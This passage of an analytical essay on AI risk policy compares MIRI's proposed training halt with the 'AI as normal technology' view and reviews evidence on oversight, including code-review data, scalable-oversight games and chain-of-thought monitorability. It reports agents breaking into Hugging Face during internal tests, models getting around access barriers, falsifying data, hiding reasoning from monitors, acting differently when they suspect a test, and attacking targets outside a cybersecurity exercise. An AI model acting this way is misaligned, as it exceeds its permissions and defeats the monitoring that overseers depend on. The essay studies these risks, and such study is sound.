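Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, drafted an agreement for the United States and China to lead and other countries to join. It would ban new training on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but people could keep using existing models. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds a lower cap of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which is further training of an existing model. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

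Aguirre's ban begins at a thousand times as much computation, more than any model trained by March 2025 had used, and he presents this threshold as a starting point that governments could adjust. He would also limit the rate at which a system runs to 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly the output of 100,000 H100 chips. This second limit is partly a remedy for the speed gap, since it restricts how fast a model can act as well as how capable it can become. He would back up both limits with licensing and strict liability for developers of systems that combine all three dangerous properties. Under strict liability, developers pay for harm even if nobody can show that they were careless.

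None of these numbers is known to be the point at which AI becomes dangerous. Scher and colleagues call theirs a best guess and set it low because they think setting it too high could be fatal.

### When a halt could end

If the danger comes from capability itself, a pause is useful only for what people accomplish during it. If alignment is still unsolved when the pause ends, developers will resume building systems whose aims they cannot set, and they may do so from a more dangerous position. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year as algorithms improve. At that rate, if research continued through a six-month pause in training, a model trained after the pause would be about as capable as one trained before it with 1.7 times the computation.

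The harder alignment is, the longer a halt would need to last. Scher and colleagues accept that five years, longer than the year or two Amodei has in mind, might reduce the risk substantially, but they would plan for decades. MIRI can imagine alignment taking several generations of researchers.

Much of this disagreement is about whether AI could do the research. If thousands of AI systems could work on alignment day and night, a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and that systems strong enough to solve it may be too dangerous to trust with it. That would be a serious obstacle if every system fell into one of these two groups. But some systems may be capable enough to help and still too weak to escape their supervisors, and nobody has shown that such systems cannot exist.

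The draft agreement suggests several conditions for lifting the halt:

- a strong field of alignment research that has solved relevant problems for years;
- an established consensus that its methods would work on a superintelligence;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI;
- a cautious development project under global monitoring.

World leaders could add others, such as plans for dealing with unemployment or concentrated power.

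These conditions are hard to reconcile with the no-retry premise. If good behaviour in weaker systems reveals little about a superintelligence, years of success with weaker systems should not be very reassuring either. MIRI's answer is a scientific theory that predicts from a system's training how it will behave once it has real power. But MIRI also says that people could test such a theory only once under the conditions that matter. A halt could therefore end only if people accepted some risk in relying on the theory, though they would be in a better position than today's developers, who have no such theory.

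### Objections and replies

Many critics doubt that anyone can know so much about the aims of a system that does not exist. A review of the book in Lawfare calls its thesis unproven and says it leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would really defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system arrives. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, roughly the first two-thirds of the book retells a story that its proponents had mostly worked out between 2005 and 2008. They could not have based it on studying today's language models, which came much later, though the argument's age does not make it wrong.

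The reading list of 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* includes *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. The word "unfalsifiable" is partly fair. Defenders of the argument treat misbehaviour in current models as a warning, but they discount good behaviour because a scheming model would also behave well. This evidence can raise their estimate of the danger but hardly lower it. They could answer that a real understanding of how models work inside would count against their argument, and that researchers do not yet have it.

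Scher and colleagues instead reply that the case for a halt does not require certainty. They argue that no government would accept a 10% chance of human extinction from any other technology, and they cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. This argument is more persuasive than the book's because it requires much less confidence in the premises. But it also makes the downsides of a halt matter more, because if the risk is only around 10%, the disaster probably would not have happened even without a halt.

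Another objection is that compute limits become less effective as training methods improve. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, after a little over four years a model trained with 10^22 FLOP would match one trained with 10^24 FLOP today. Developers could then match models that the draft agreement now forbids while using barely enough compute to require monitoring. Single discoveries can also have a large effect. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation required by a factor of about seven. Yudkowsky proposed continuing to lower the limit, but governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues regard as morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

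They would therefore also restrict research, including work on more efficient training and faster AI chips. They admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this work, so inspectors could interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. This oversight seems manageable for a few years, but it would become harder if knowledge spread or someone found a method that needed little computation. Aguirre also expects compute limits to become less useful over time, and he presents them as a way to gain time for more detailed regulation.

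A halt must also cover rival states. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Their plan for verifying a halt relies on the small number of companies in the chip supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that TSMC uses. Inspectors could track new chips from the factory, while intelligence agencies could look for existing ones through sales records, electricity use and informants. The United States or China could demand an inspection at short notice.

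Finding the chips is easier than establishing what people do with them. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the proposed treaty, Scher (2025) acknowledged the difficulty of telling harmless AI work from dangerous work. The draft borrows many of its methods from nuclear treaties, but its drafters note that precedents show such measures are feasible, not that they would succeed here. The treaty would also have to meet a higher standard, because a nuclear treaty can be worthwhile even if a few more countries acquire weapons, whereas on MIRI's premises a single secret superintelligence would be fatal. The agreement would therefore allow sanctions, cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes against facilities that were developing superintelligence. Enforcing it against a nuclear-armed state could itself cause a catastrophe.

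A halt also depends on supervision, but of chips, factories and researchers instead of AI systems. Its advocates can reasonably argue that this is easier, because a data centre cannot copy itself and doesn't get better at deceiving inspectors each year. Governments would still have to be willing to inspect and to act on violations, and Scher and colleagues say that the political will does not yet exist.

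Finally, a halt would give up large benefits. Scher and colleagues list forgone AI capabilities among its drawbacks, along with losses to industry and financial markets, the end of the US lead in AI, and new powers that governments could abuse. They would keep existing models in use and permit specialised systems, such as those for medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. Aguirre believes Tool AI could provide almost everything people want from more advanced systems.

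How long a halt could last before it led to more deaths than it prevented depends heavily on whether he is right. As a rough calculation, a halt that removed a 10% chance of extinction would save, on average, 800 million of the 8 billion people now alive. About 60 million people die each year. On the extremely generous assumption that superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths, the halt would lead to more deaths than it prevented after about 13 years. If Tool AI could prevent three-quarters of the deaths without superintelligence, this would take about 53 years. With MIRI's 90% instead of 10%, the figures would be 120 and 480 years. All of these periods would be longer if future generations were counted, and shorter if some country secretly broke the halt.

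## The argument that AI is a normal technology

The case for a halt assumes that a sufficiently capable AI system will eventually become powerful. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think people can prevent this. Their 2025 paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the fullest case against the view that AI's danger comes from capability itself. They expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, and they compare its importance to that of electricity. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should control, and they think this requires neither drastic laws nor a technical breakthrough.

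### Capability and power

"AI as Normal Technology" defines power as the ability to change one's environment. A chess program that beats every grandmaster has almost no power because it can only suggest moves, while a crude program that opens and closes a dam's floodgates has a great deal.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe two steps that could lead to a loss of control. AI systems first gain power as they become more capable, then act against people's interests. Those who fear superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent the first step, so they look to alignment to prevent the second. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead prevent the first step by limiting what people allow AI systems to do.

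They also think the usual comparison between human and machine intelligence is misleading. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools, and AI is one more tool. The relevant comparison is therefore between AI alone and people using AI. A human partner adds almost nothing in chess, which rewards fast calculation, but they think few important tasks are like chess.

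MIRI's researchers expect a capable enough system to take power without being given it, for example by deceiving its users or breaking into computers. Hacking and persuasion do blur the distinction between capability and power, because a system can use either one to gain power directly. The distinction is much clearer for abilities such as proving theorems or reading X-rays.

### Slow adoption and the time it gives institutions

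New AI methods affect the world only after companies have built products with them and organisations have changed how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, as it did with electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they rearranged whole factories around production lines. Similarly, 40% of US adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

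Safety concerns slow adoption further. A chess program can lose millions of practice games without harming anyone, but a self-driving car can't learn by crashing, and the technology took more than two decades to develop. A tool that the software company Epic built to predict sepsis did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which meant the doctor already suspected it. Such errors are hard to find in complex models, and organisations that make consequential predictions about people still mostly use simple statistics.

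The central claim of Narayanan and Kapoor's (2025) *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* is that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. They conclude that institutions have many chances to intervene and need not worry as much about how fast capabilities grow.

Slow adoption protects against less than it first appears to. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a factory or satisfy a hospital's safety committee. A developer can also cause harm before it has any customers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in internal tests, and the model mainly responsible was for internal use only. The claim about timing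 holds only if "deployment" includes a developer's own tests, and slow adoption by everyone else gives no protection against harm from those tests.

### Directing and checking AI

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. Factory work changed in a similar way, from manual labour to setting up, monitoring and repairing machines.

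Software engineering is the furthest along in adopting AI. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview, Narayanan said that AI already wrote most code but that the number of employed software engineers was still growing. He divides their work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes testing it and taking responsibility for it. AI has reduced the time engineers spend writing code, and the other two parts have expanded to fill that time. His interviewer, the political scientist Yascha Mounk, asked why AI would not take over those parts too within three to ten years, perhaps in new companies designed around it. Narayanan called this a key point of disagreement with his critics. Employment figures cannot settle it, and they are even weaker evidence about safety, because they show that companies still pay people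 to check code but not whether those people would catch a dangerous error.

The 2025 paper does not propose that a person approve every action. Its authors think this either turns the reviewer into a rubber stamp or loses out to a less safe competitor. They rely on methods that lie between approving everything and trusting the system completely:

- audits before release and at intervals afterwards;
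- monitoring that alerts people when a system departs from its expected behaviour;
- fail-safes, which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and circuit breakers like those in financial markets;
- least privilege, the security rule that a program gets only the access its task requires;
- designs that let people reverse a system's actions;
- simpler and more reliable AI systems that check more capable ones and refer uncertain cases to people.

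Nuclear power stations already combine several of these. Automatic systems handle tasks that require superhuman speed, and operators keep control of the plant as a whole. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so a power cut drops the rods and stops the chain reaction without a human decision.

A fail-safe for an AI agent is harder to design, because stopping is not always safe. An agent that halts halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system might leave doctors unable to read either copy. Least privilege is more dependable, as the earlier patient-records example showed, provided the agent cannot get around the restriction.

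Using AI to check AI works only if the two do not cooperate against their supervisors. Boaz Barak (2026), in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, gives a reason to think they won't. Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, observes that current models usually fail by pursuing the assigned task in a bad way, not by secretly pursuing some unrelated goal. If so, a model told to catch misbehaviour will try to catch it, even when it is watching a copy of itself. He accepts that this could change as models improve. Agents with the same task can also cooperate in ways nobody intended. In the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately but divided up the work and shared discoveries, according to The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control*. This fits Barak's description, since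 the agents were still pursuing their assigned tasks, but that did not prevent the break-in.

### Resilience and the case against restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a policy of resilience, which means improving society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, wherever the harm comes from. Governments could defend against cyberattacks by paying for AI-assisted security testing in hospitals, schools and power grids, and against biological weapons by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. Early warning systems, mandatory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers would help with many kinds of harm. Most of these measures would be worth having even if AI danger did come from capability itself.

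They would also make reducing uncertainty a goal of policy. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that research might show it to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers put its chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 at about 2%, but it was always either going to hit or going to miss, and further measurements settled which. The comparison is incomplete because astronomers can watch an asteroid without bringing it closer, whereas researchers may be able to learn whether very capable systems are dangerous only by building them.

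For similar reasons they reject policies based on estimated probabilities of catastrophe, such as the 10% figure that Scher and colleagues use. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, but nobody has a record of comparable AI catastrophes or a precise model of how one would happen. This is a fair criticism of the numbers, but a government still has to judge the risk. If it allows development to continue, it is treating the risk as low enough to accept while research goes on, whether or not it estimates a probability.

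"AI as Normal Technology" argues that nonproliferation, meaning restrictions on who may build or obtain advanced AI, would increase the danger. Knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread, and falling costs would make enforcement steadily more intrusive, as with compute limits. If only a few companies were allowed to build such models, they would gain power, and thousands of products would depend on the same few systems. One flaw could then affect all those products, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Few outside researchers would have enough access to find the flaw first.

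In the May 2026 essay, they add that nuclear inspectors could focus on enriched uranium, but AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. Scher and colleagues would answer that advanced chips are one. That is true for training a new leading model, but copying a published model takes only a hard disk. Controlling chips could therefore help enforce a halt on new models but would do little to contain an ability that has already spread.

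Narayanan and Kapoor also cite fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual inputs to make it fail. Fuzzers have for years been far better than unaided people at finding flaws. Anyone can download them, and defenders have made them a standard tool. The precedent is encouraging but incomplete, because a fuzzer only finds flaws and a person still has to turn them into attacks, whereas an AI agent may be able to do both.

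Resilience is hard to achieve in practice, as its proponents acknowledge, because it requires legislatures, agencies, hospitals and software companies to act together, and the US federal government is bad at organising this. Restrictions on AI companies are easier because the executive branch can impose them alone. After the July break-in, the head of Hugging Face asked for full details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Both requests fit a policy of resilience well, but he had to make them after the attack.

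### Central control or wide distribution

Some of the measures that Narayanan and Kapoor favour would make a superintelligence harder to control if anyone built one. The clearest example is encouraging developers to publish their models for anyone to run. They admit this and see no compromise that would satisfy both sides, because guarding against a superintelligence requires central control, while guarding against people who misuse AI to gain power requires spreading it widely.

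Barak thinks neither extreme is likely to end well, and that the right balance varies with the danger. In cybersecurity he puts at least as much weight on distribution as on control, because AI could make bugs cheap to fix and give a small hospital the equivalent of a full-time security team. He is less sure about biological weapons, since many attackers may already be able to get the materials and equipment but lack the knowledge. He wants models to refuse dangerous requests in that area, but expects this only to buy time for better vaccines and virus detection, because freely available models will keep improving.

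The Hugging Face break-in showed that restrictions meant to hold back attackers can also hinder their victims. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that the company could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's leading models to defend itself, because the US government had made both developers limit their models' cybersecurity abilities. Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open model instead, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the OpenAI Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics*. But if OpenAI had published the model behind the attack, nobody could have switched off every copy.

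Barak worries about concentrated power at least as much as he worries about accidents. A government could give sensitive work to AI systems that never leak, resign or report wrongdoing. He would not rely on the systems to refuse to help with an illegal seizure of power, because a model working on classified material has too little information about the outside world to recognise one. He wants courts, legislatures and journalists to have their own strong AI so that they can check how officials use theirs.

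He regards a verified pause as a legitimate option but, like Scher, expects verification to be difficult. Companies forbidden to train new models might also compete harder to sell the old ones, and rivals might be unable to catch up with the leading developers. His employer, OpenAI, profits from wide use of its models, so one might discount some of his argument for distribution, but his warning about entrenching the leaders runs against OpenAI's interest.

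Distributing models is also much harder to reverse than restricting them. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to promote open models cautiously and be ready to change course, but a government cannot recall a model once it is published.

### Whether competition gives agents power too early

The argument is weakest on companies' incentives. If people grant AI its power, the outcome depends on whether they wait until supervision is ready, and a company whose rivals move faster has a reason not to wait.

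Narayanan and Kapoor accept that competition has often led companies to neglect safety, as in steamboats, mining and early aviation. They think such races end when regulators make companies bear the cost of the harm they do. Their best recent example is self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and became the market leader. Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

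That example depends on conditions that may not hold for AI agents. A car crash is visible and fairly easy to trace to the car, and regulators could take away a company's licence. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the companies caused and regulators have been slow to act. An agent that writes software may be more like social media. A flaw it introduces could go unnoticed for a year before an attacker exploits it, and the attacker would get the blame.

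They also expect market forces to help, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using. Market pressure should reduce frequent mistakes that harm customers, but it works less well for rare disasters that harm other people. As a simplified example, suppose an agent causes one serious failure in every 1,000 tasks, and each failure does $10,000 of harm, of which the company using the agent pays $1,000. Suppose also that human review costs $2 a task and would prevent every failure. Review would prevent an average of $10 of harm per task but save the company only $1, so the company does better without it, and competitors that keep reviewing have higher costs.

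Liability for the full $10,000 would reverse the company's choice. But liability works only if someone can trace the harm and the company can pay for it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a large enough company might destroy civilisation along with itself, and its bankruptcy would not repair that harm. They propose preventing any company from becoming that large.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, present their position on the 2026 incidents as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They observe that safety researchers have mostly interpreted the incidents as an alignment crisis. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, want investigators to look past the models' behaviour to OpenAI's management decisions and the environment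 it designed. They fear that talk of "rogue" agents will give the company a defence.

Liability and regulation take time to put in place, so the argument depends heavily on adoption staying slow until they are. Adoption has been fastest in software, and AI developers are software companies. They can give an agent access to their own systems in an afternoon, without waiting for a customer or a regulator.

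### What would count against the view

Narayanan and Kapoor proposed two tests. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think good human forecasters are already close to the limit because such events depend heavily on chance. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Either ability would make AI harder to supervise. Supervisors would struggle to judge the plans of a system that could see much further ahead than they could, and a system that could talk people into harming themselves could probably talk a supervisor into giving it more access.

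The predictions are hard to score. Elections have definite results, but "AI as Normal Technology" doesn't specify which questions to use or by what margin AI would have to outperform humans. It also says it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as overconfidence in forecasting or impatience in persuasion. Nobody can judge the forecasting prediction right or wrong until these terms are settled.

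Persuasion is even harder to test. The authors discount an experiment in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity willingly. By that standard, even an AI raising far more money than professional fundraisers would not refute their argument. That result should still worry them, since some of the same skills might persuade an employee to hand over a password. In a decisive experiment, an AI would have to persuade people to do something that clearly harmed them, and few ethics committees would approve that.

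More direct evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view would be agents repeatedly gaining serious power that nobody had granted, in organisations that had competently applied least privilege and monitoring. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to make agents prove reliable on minor decisions before giving them control of consequential ones, so it would count against their view if companies widely skipped that step.

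Some critics think the view already fails. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the original paper is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Even if so, that isn't evidence that the paper is wrong. A better criticism starts from the 2025 guide, where Narayanan and Kapoor call their own thesis a very weak claim that many readers find "almost tautological". If the thesis is only that many steps lie between a capability and its effects, even a supporter of a halt could agree with it. Narayanan and Kapoor's case against restriction depends on the stronger claim that people will use those steps well.

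They have also become more cautious about AI systems that build more capable successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. In 2025 they wrote that their argument would hold even if AI systems improved themselves, because many limits on a system's power lie outside the system. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defended the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He still denied that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. *At a glance* lists an August 2026 essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from two case studies that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. Two cases are not many, and the conclusion could change as agents improve. That would matter because an agent that could do such research would start work inside a developer's laboratory,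 where slow adoption elsewhere offers the least protection.

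## Measurements of how well people can check more capable systems

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend a growing share of their working time checking what AI systems produce. Software is a good place to see whether checking keeps up, because companies record who wrote and reviewed each code change. It is harder to find out whether reviewers understand what they approve, so researchers have studied this using games, staged tests and the reasoning that models write down.

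### More code than reviewers could read

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can inspect before someone merges them into the main version. They were submitted by 802 developers at one mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their monthly merged changes within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 changes a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of all changes as written by AI.

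AI may have caused only part of the increase. To estimate its share, the researchers measured how each developer's output changed after they began using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Because people started at different times, this method can separate the effect of AI from events that affected everyone at once, such as the order to double output. The preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46, but this is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools. Two methods that compared these developers only with colleagues who had not yet started found smaller effects, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Reviewers still had to handle the whole increase, whatever its cause.

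The company made 3.1 times as many changes as before, while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewer examined rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers commented on about 39% of changes at first and 21% later, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half.

These percentages understate the shift because the total number of changes also grew. For every 100 changes the company handled in the earlier period, it handled 310 in the later one. On that scale, the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase, while the number with a human comment rose from 39 to 65, an increase of two-thirds.

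This is clearly a speed gap, and the company could have closed it by assigning more reviewers or accepting fewer changes. Instead, it mostly automated review, and late in the period it began approving some changes automatically. The AI's abilities did not make that choice necessary, but a target based on the number of merged changes, with no measure of review, encouraged it.

It is hard to tell whether the code became worse. The share of changes that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. The share of submissions that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same collection of code. He et al. take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

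A slower decline remains possible. People revert only the faults they notice, so less review could lead to fewer reverts. Reverts per developer rose by an estimated factor of 1.4, but the number of all changes rose by a factor of 1.8, so the share of changes that were reverted fell. A security flaw could also stay hidden for longer than the study lasted. The merge rate is even weaker evidence, since it will stay high if reviewers become more lenient.

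The people who did review AI-written changes do not seem to have been careless. These changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

Public code shows a similar but less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI research code from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically eight percentage points lower. The difference disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could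 detect any AI use, so AI cannot fully explain the low rate.

In the open-source projects covered by *On Autopilot?* (2026), most changes people made with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the code got these changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The reverse was true of changes made without AI.

### Weaker models overseeing stronger ones

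Researchers cannot tell from review rates whether a reviewer would recognise a bad change. To measure that, they need cases where they already know the right answer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had weaker AI models oversee stronger ones in four games. No people played, so the results apply directly to AI supervisors and only by analogy to human ones.

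The researchers scored the players with Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict who will win. If the overseer's rating is E_o and the rating of the system it oversees is E_s, the overseer's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_s − E_o)/400))

With equal ratings the chance is 1/2. If the system leads by 400 points, the exponent is 1 and the chance is 1/11, or about 9%.

Each model had two ratings in each game, one for overseeing and one for defeating oversight. The researchers compared these with the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They modelled skill at a game as flat until a model is able enough to play, then rising in a straight line as general ability increases, then flat again when further ability no longer helps.

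The slopes of the two lines determine whether supervision keeps up. Suppose 100 points of general ability add 80 points to a model's skill at defeating oversight but only 40 to its skill at overseeing. A supervisor that stays the same distance behind in general ability will then fall further behind in the game as both models improve.

| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point general gap |
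|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among six players | Both sides improved, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two models is arguing for the right answer | Judges improved, debaters did not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw in a program | Both sides improved, attackers faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping in a role-play | Overseers improved, the escaping AI did not | 9.4% |

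The figure for debate is the highest of the four, but it is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. All four percentages come from the fitted lines, not from matches between models 400 points apart.

The estimates also cover chains of supervisors, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. The chain works only if every step succeeds. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in some game over a system of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. Overseeing a system 400 points more able in one step cancels the advantage, so the chance of success is 50%. Two steps of 200 points succeed 76% of the time each, or 58% together. Four steps of 100 points succeed 85% of the time each, but only 52% together. Adding steps therefore helps only up to a point. If the overseer starts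 at a disadvantage, Engels and colleagues found that a single step usually works best.

They also calculated that if each round of a process has a 99% chance of success, and one failure would mean permanent loss of control, developers have about an even chance of still being in control after 69 rounds.

These measurements are more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a forecast. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now well out of date. The researchers instructed the models to deceive, and escaping in a game is very different from a real escape. One result also counts against the expectation, central to MIRI's argument, that more capable models deceive better. In the programming game, stronger models succeeded more often because more of their altered programs worked, but they did not hide the flaws in those programs any better.

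In 2024 two groups, Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues, tested debate with language models. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, who may lack information the debaters have, reads the transcript and chooses. A judge who can't find a flaw in an argument may still recognise it once the opponent points it out. Both groups found that hearing from stronger models could make the judge more accurate.

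Engels and colleagues extended this to more models and found that more capable judges did better on three of four sets of questions. More capable debaters were not harder to judge, partly because the design gives each persuasive debater an opponent. The method would fail if the two debaters cooperated to mislead the judge, and it would be unreliable on questions where the false answer is easier to defend.

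### Reading a model's reasoning

Developers also use AI monitors to search a model's written reasoning, its chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that this had become less reliable with its new model, GPT-6 Astra. The safety report released with the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), describes "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models.

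OpenAI tested three kinds of monitor and scored each by the share of misbehaviour it caught. One saw only the task and the model's reasoning, another saw the task and the model's actions, and the third saw everything. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the monitor that saw everything also did significantly worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most output lengths, so seeing the actions as well did not make up for less informative reasoning.

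Reviewers can often detect serious damage, such as the deletion of a company's files, from a model's actions alone, but actions are a poor guide to whether a model is doing bad work on purpose. If a model scores badly on a safety test, its actions may look the same whether it lacked the ability or held back. In that case, reviewers could not tell which had happened even with a complete record of its actions.

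Astra was less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information and better able to control its written reasoning. It could also do more without writing any reasoning. It sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI told it to. OpenAI did not know why control over written reasoning had increased, but found that this control grew during reinforcement learning and was correlated with the ability to work without written reasoning.

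This correlation is some of the best evidence that AI danger comes from capability itself, because it suggests that the progress that makes a model more useful may also make it harder to supervise. The evidence is limited, though, because it comes mainly from one company's tests of one new model. OpenAI also hopes to reverse the change in future training.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also called Astra better aligned than Sol. OpenAI had both models continue 54,218 real tasks from its employees' programming work. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of Sol's. However, the monitor judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought, which was less revealing for Astra, so it may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. If it caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 37% of Astra's, the two models would have misbehaved about equally often.

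Other tests depended less on the reasoning. When a simulated workplace system denied access or displayed a warning, Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of attempts and Astra in 19%. So some of the improvement is probably real, but nobody knows how much.

Press reports had claimed that Astra used looped transformers, a design that passes information through the same parts of a model repeatedly, letting it do more computation before it writes anything. OpenAI was "quite confident" that architecture did not explain the increased control over written reasoning. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) they mainly feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,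 to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on LessWrong, predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do its present job. One model is weak evidence for such a precise forecast. But OpenAI itself expects that further declines of this size would soon make it much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It later proposed making monitorability a condition for further progress.

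### Tests that the model recognises as tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, had three days of access to a nearly finished version of Astra. In 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, Astra wrote that it might be undergoing a test, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Astra's rate rose to 50.6% at the highest setting.

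Astra otherwise did well in Apollo's tests. In one simulated research task, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because the model so often suspected it was being tested and the evaluation was so short.

A decline in monitorability also makes other safety tests harder to interpret. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the situations where it detects no signs of a test, and never where it does detect them. If it detects signs in half the tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 1%. If it detects them in every test, evaluators will measure zero, but the rate in real use will still be 2%. Evaluators can correct for this only if they know how often the model detects signs of a test, and they learn that mostly from its written reasoning.

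Suspecting a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment. Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet. It often considered that the environment might be fake, sometimes for good reasons. If it attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, the result would be weaker evidence of how it would treat real targets. But AISI noted that models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their instructions.

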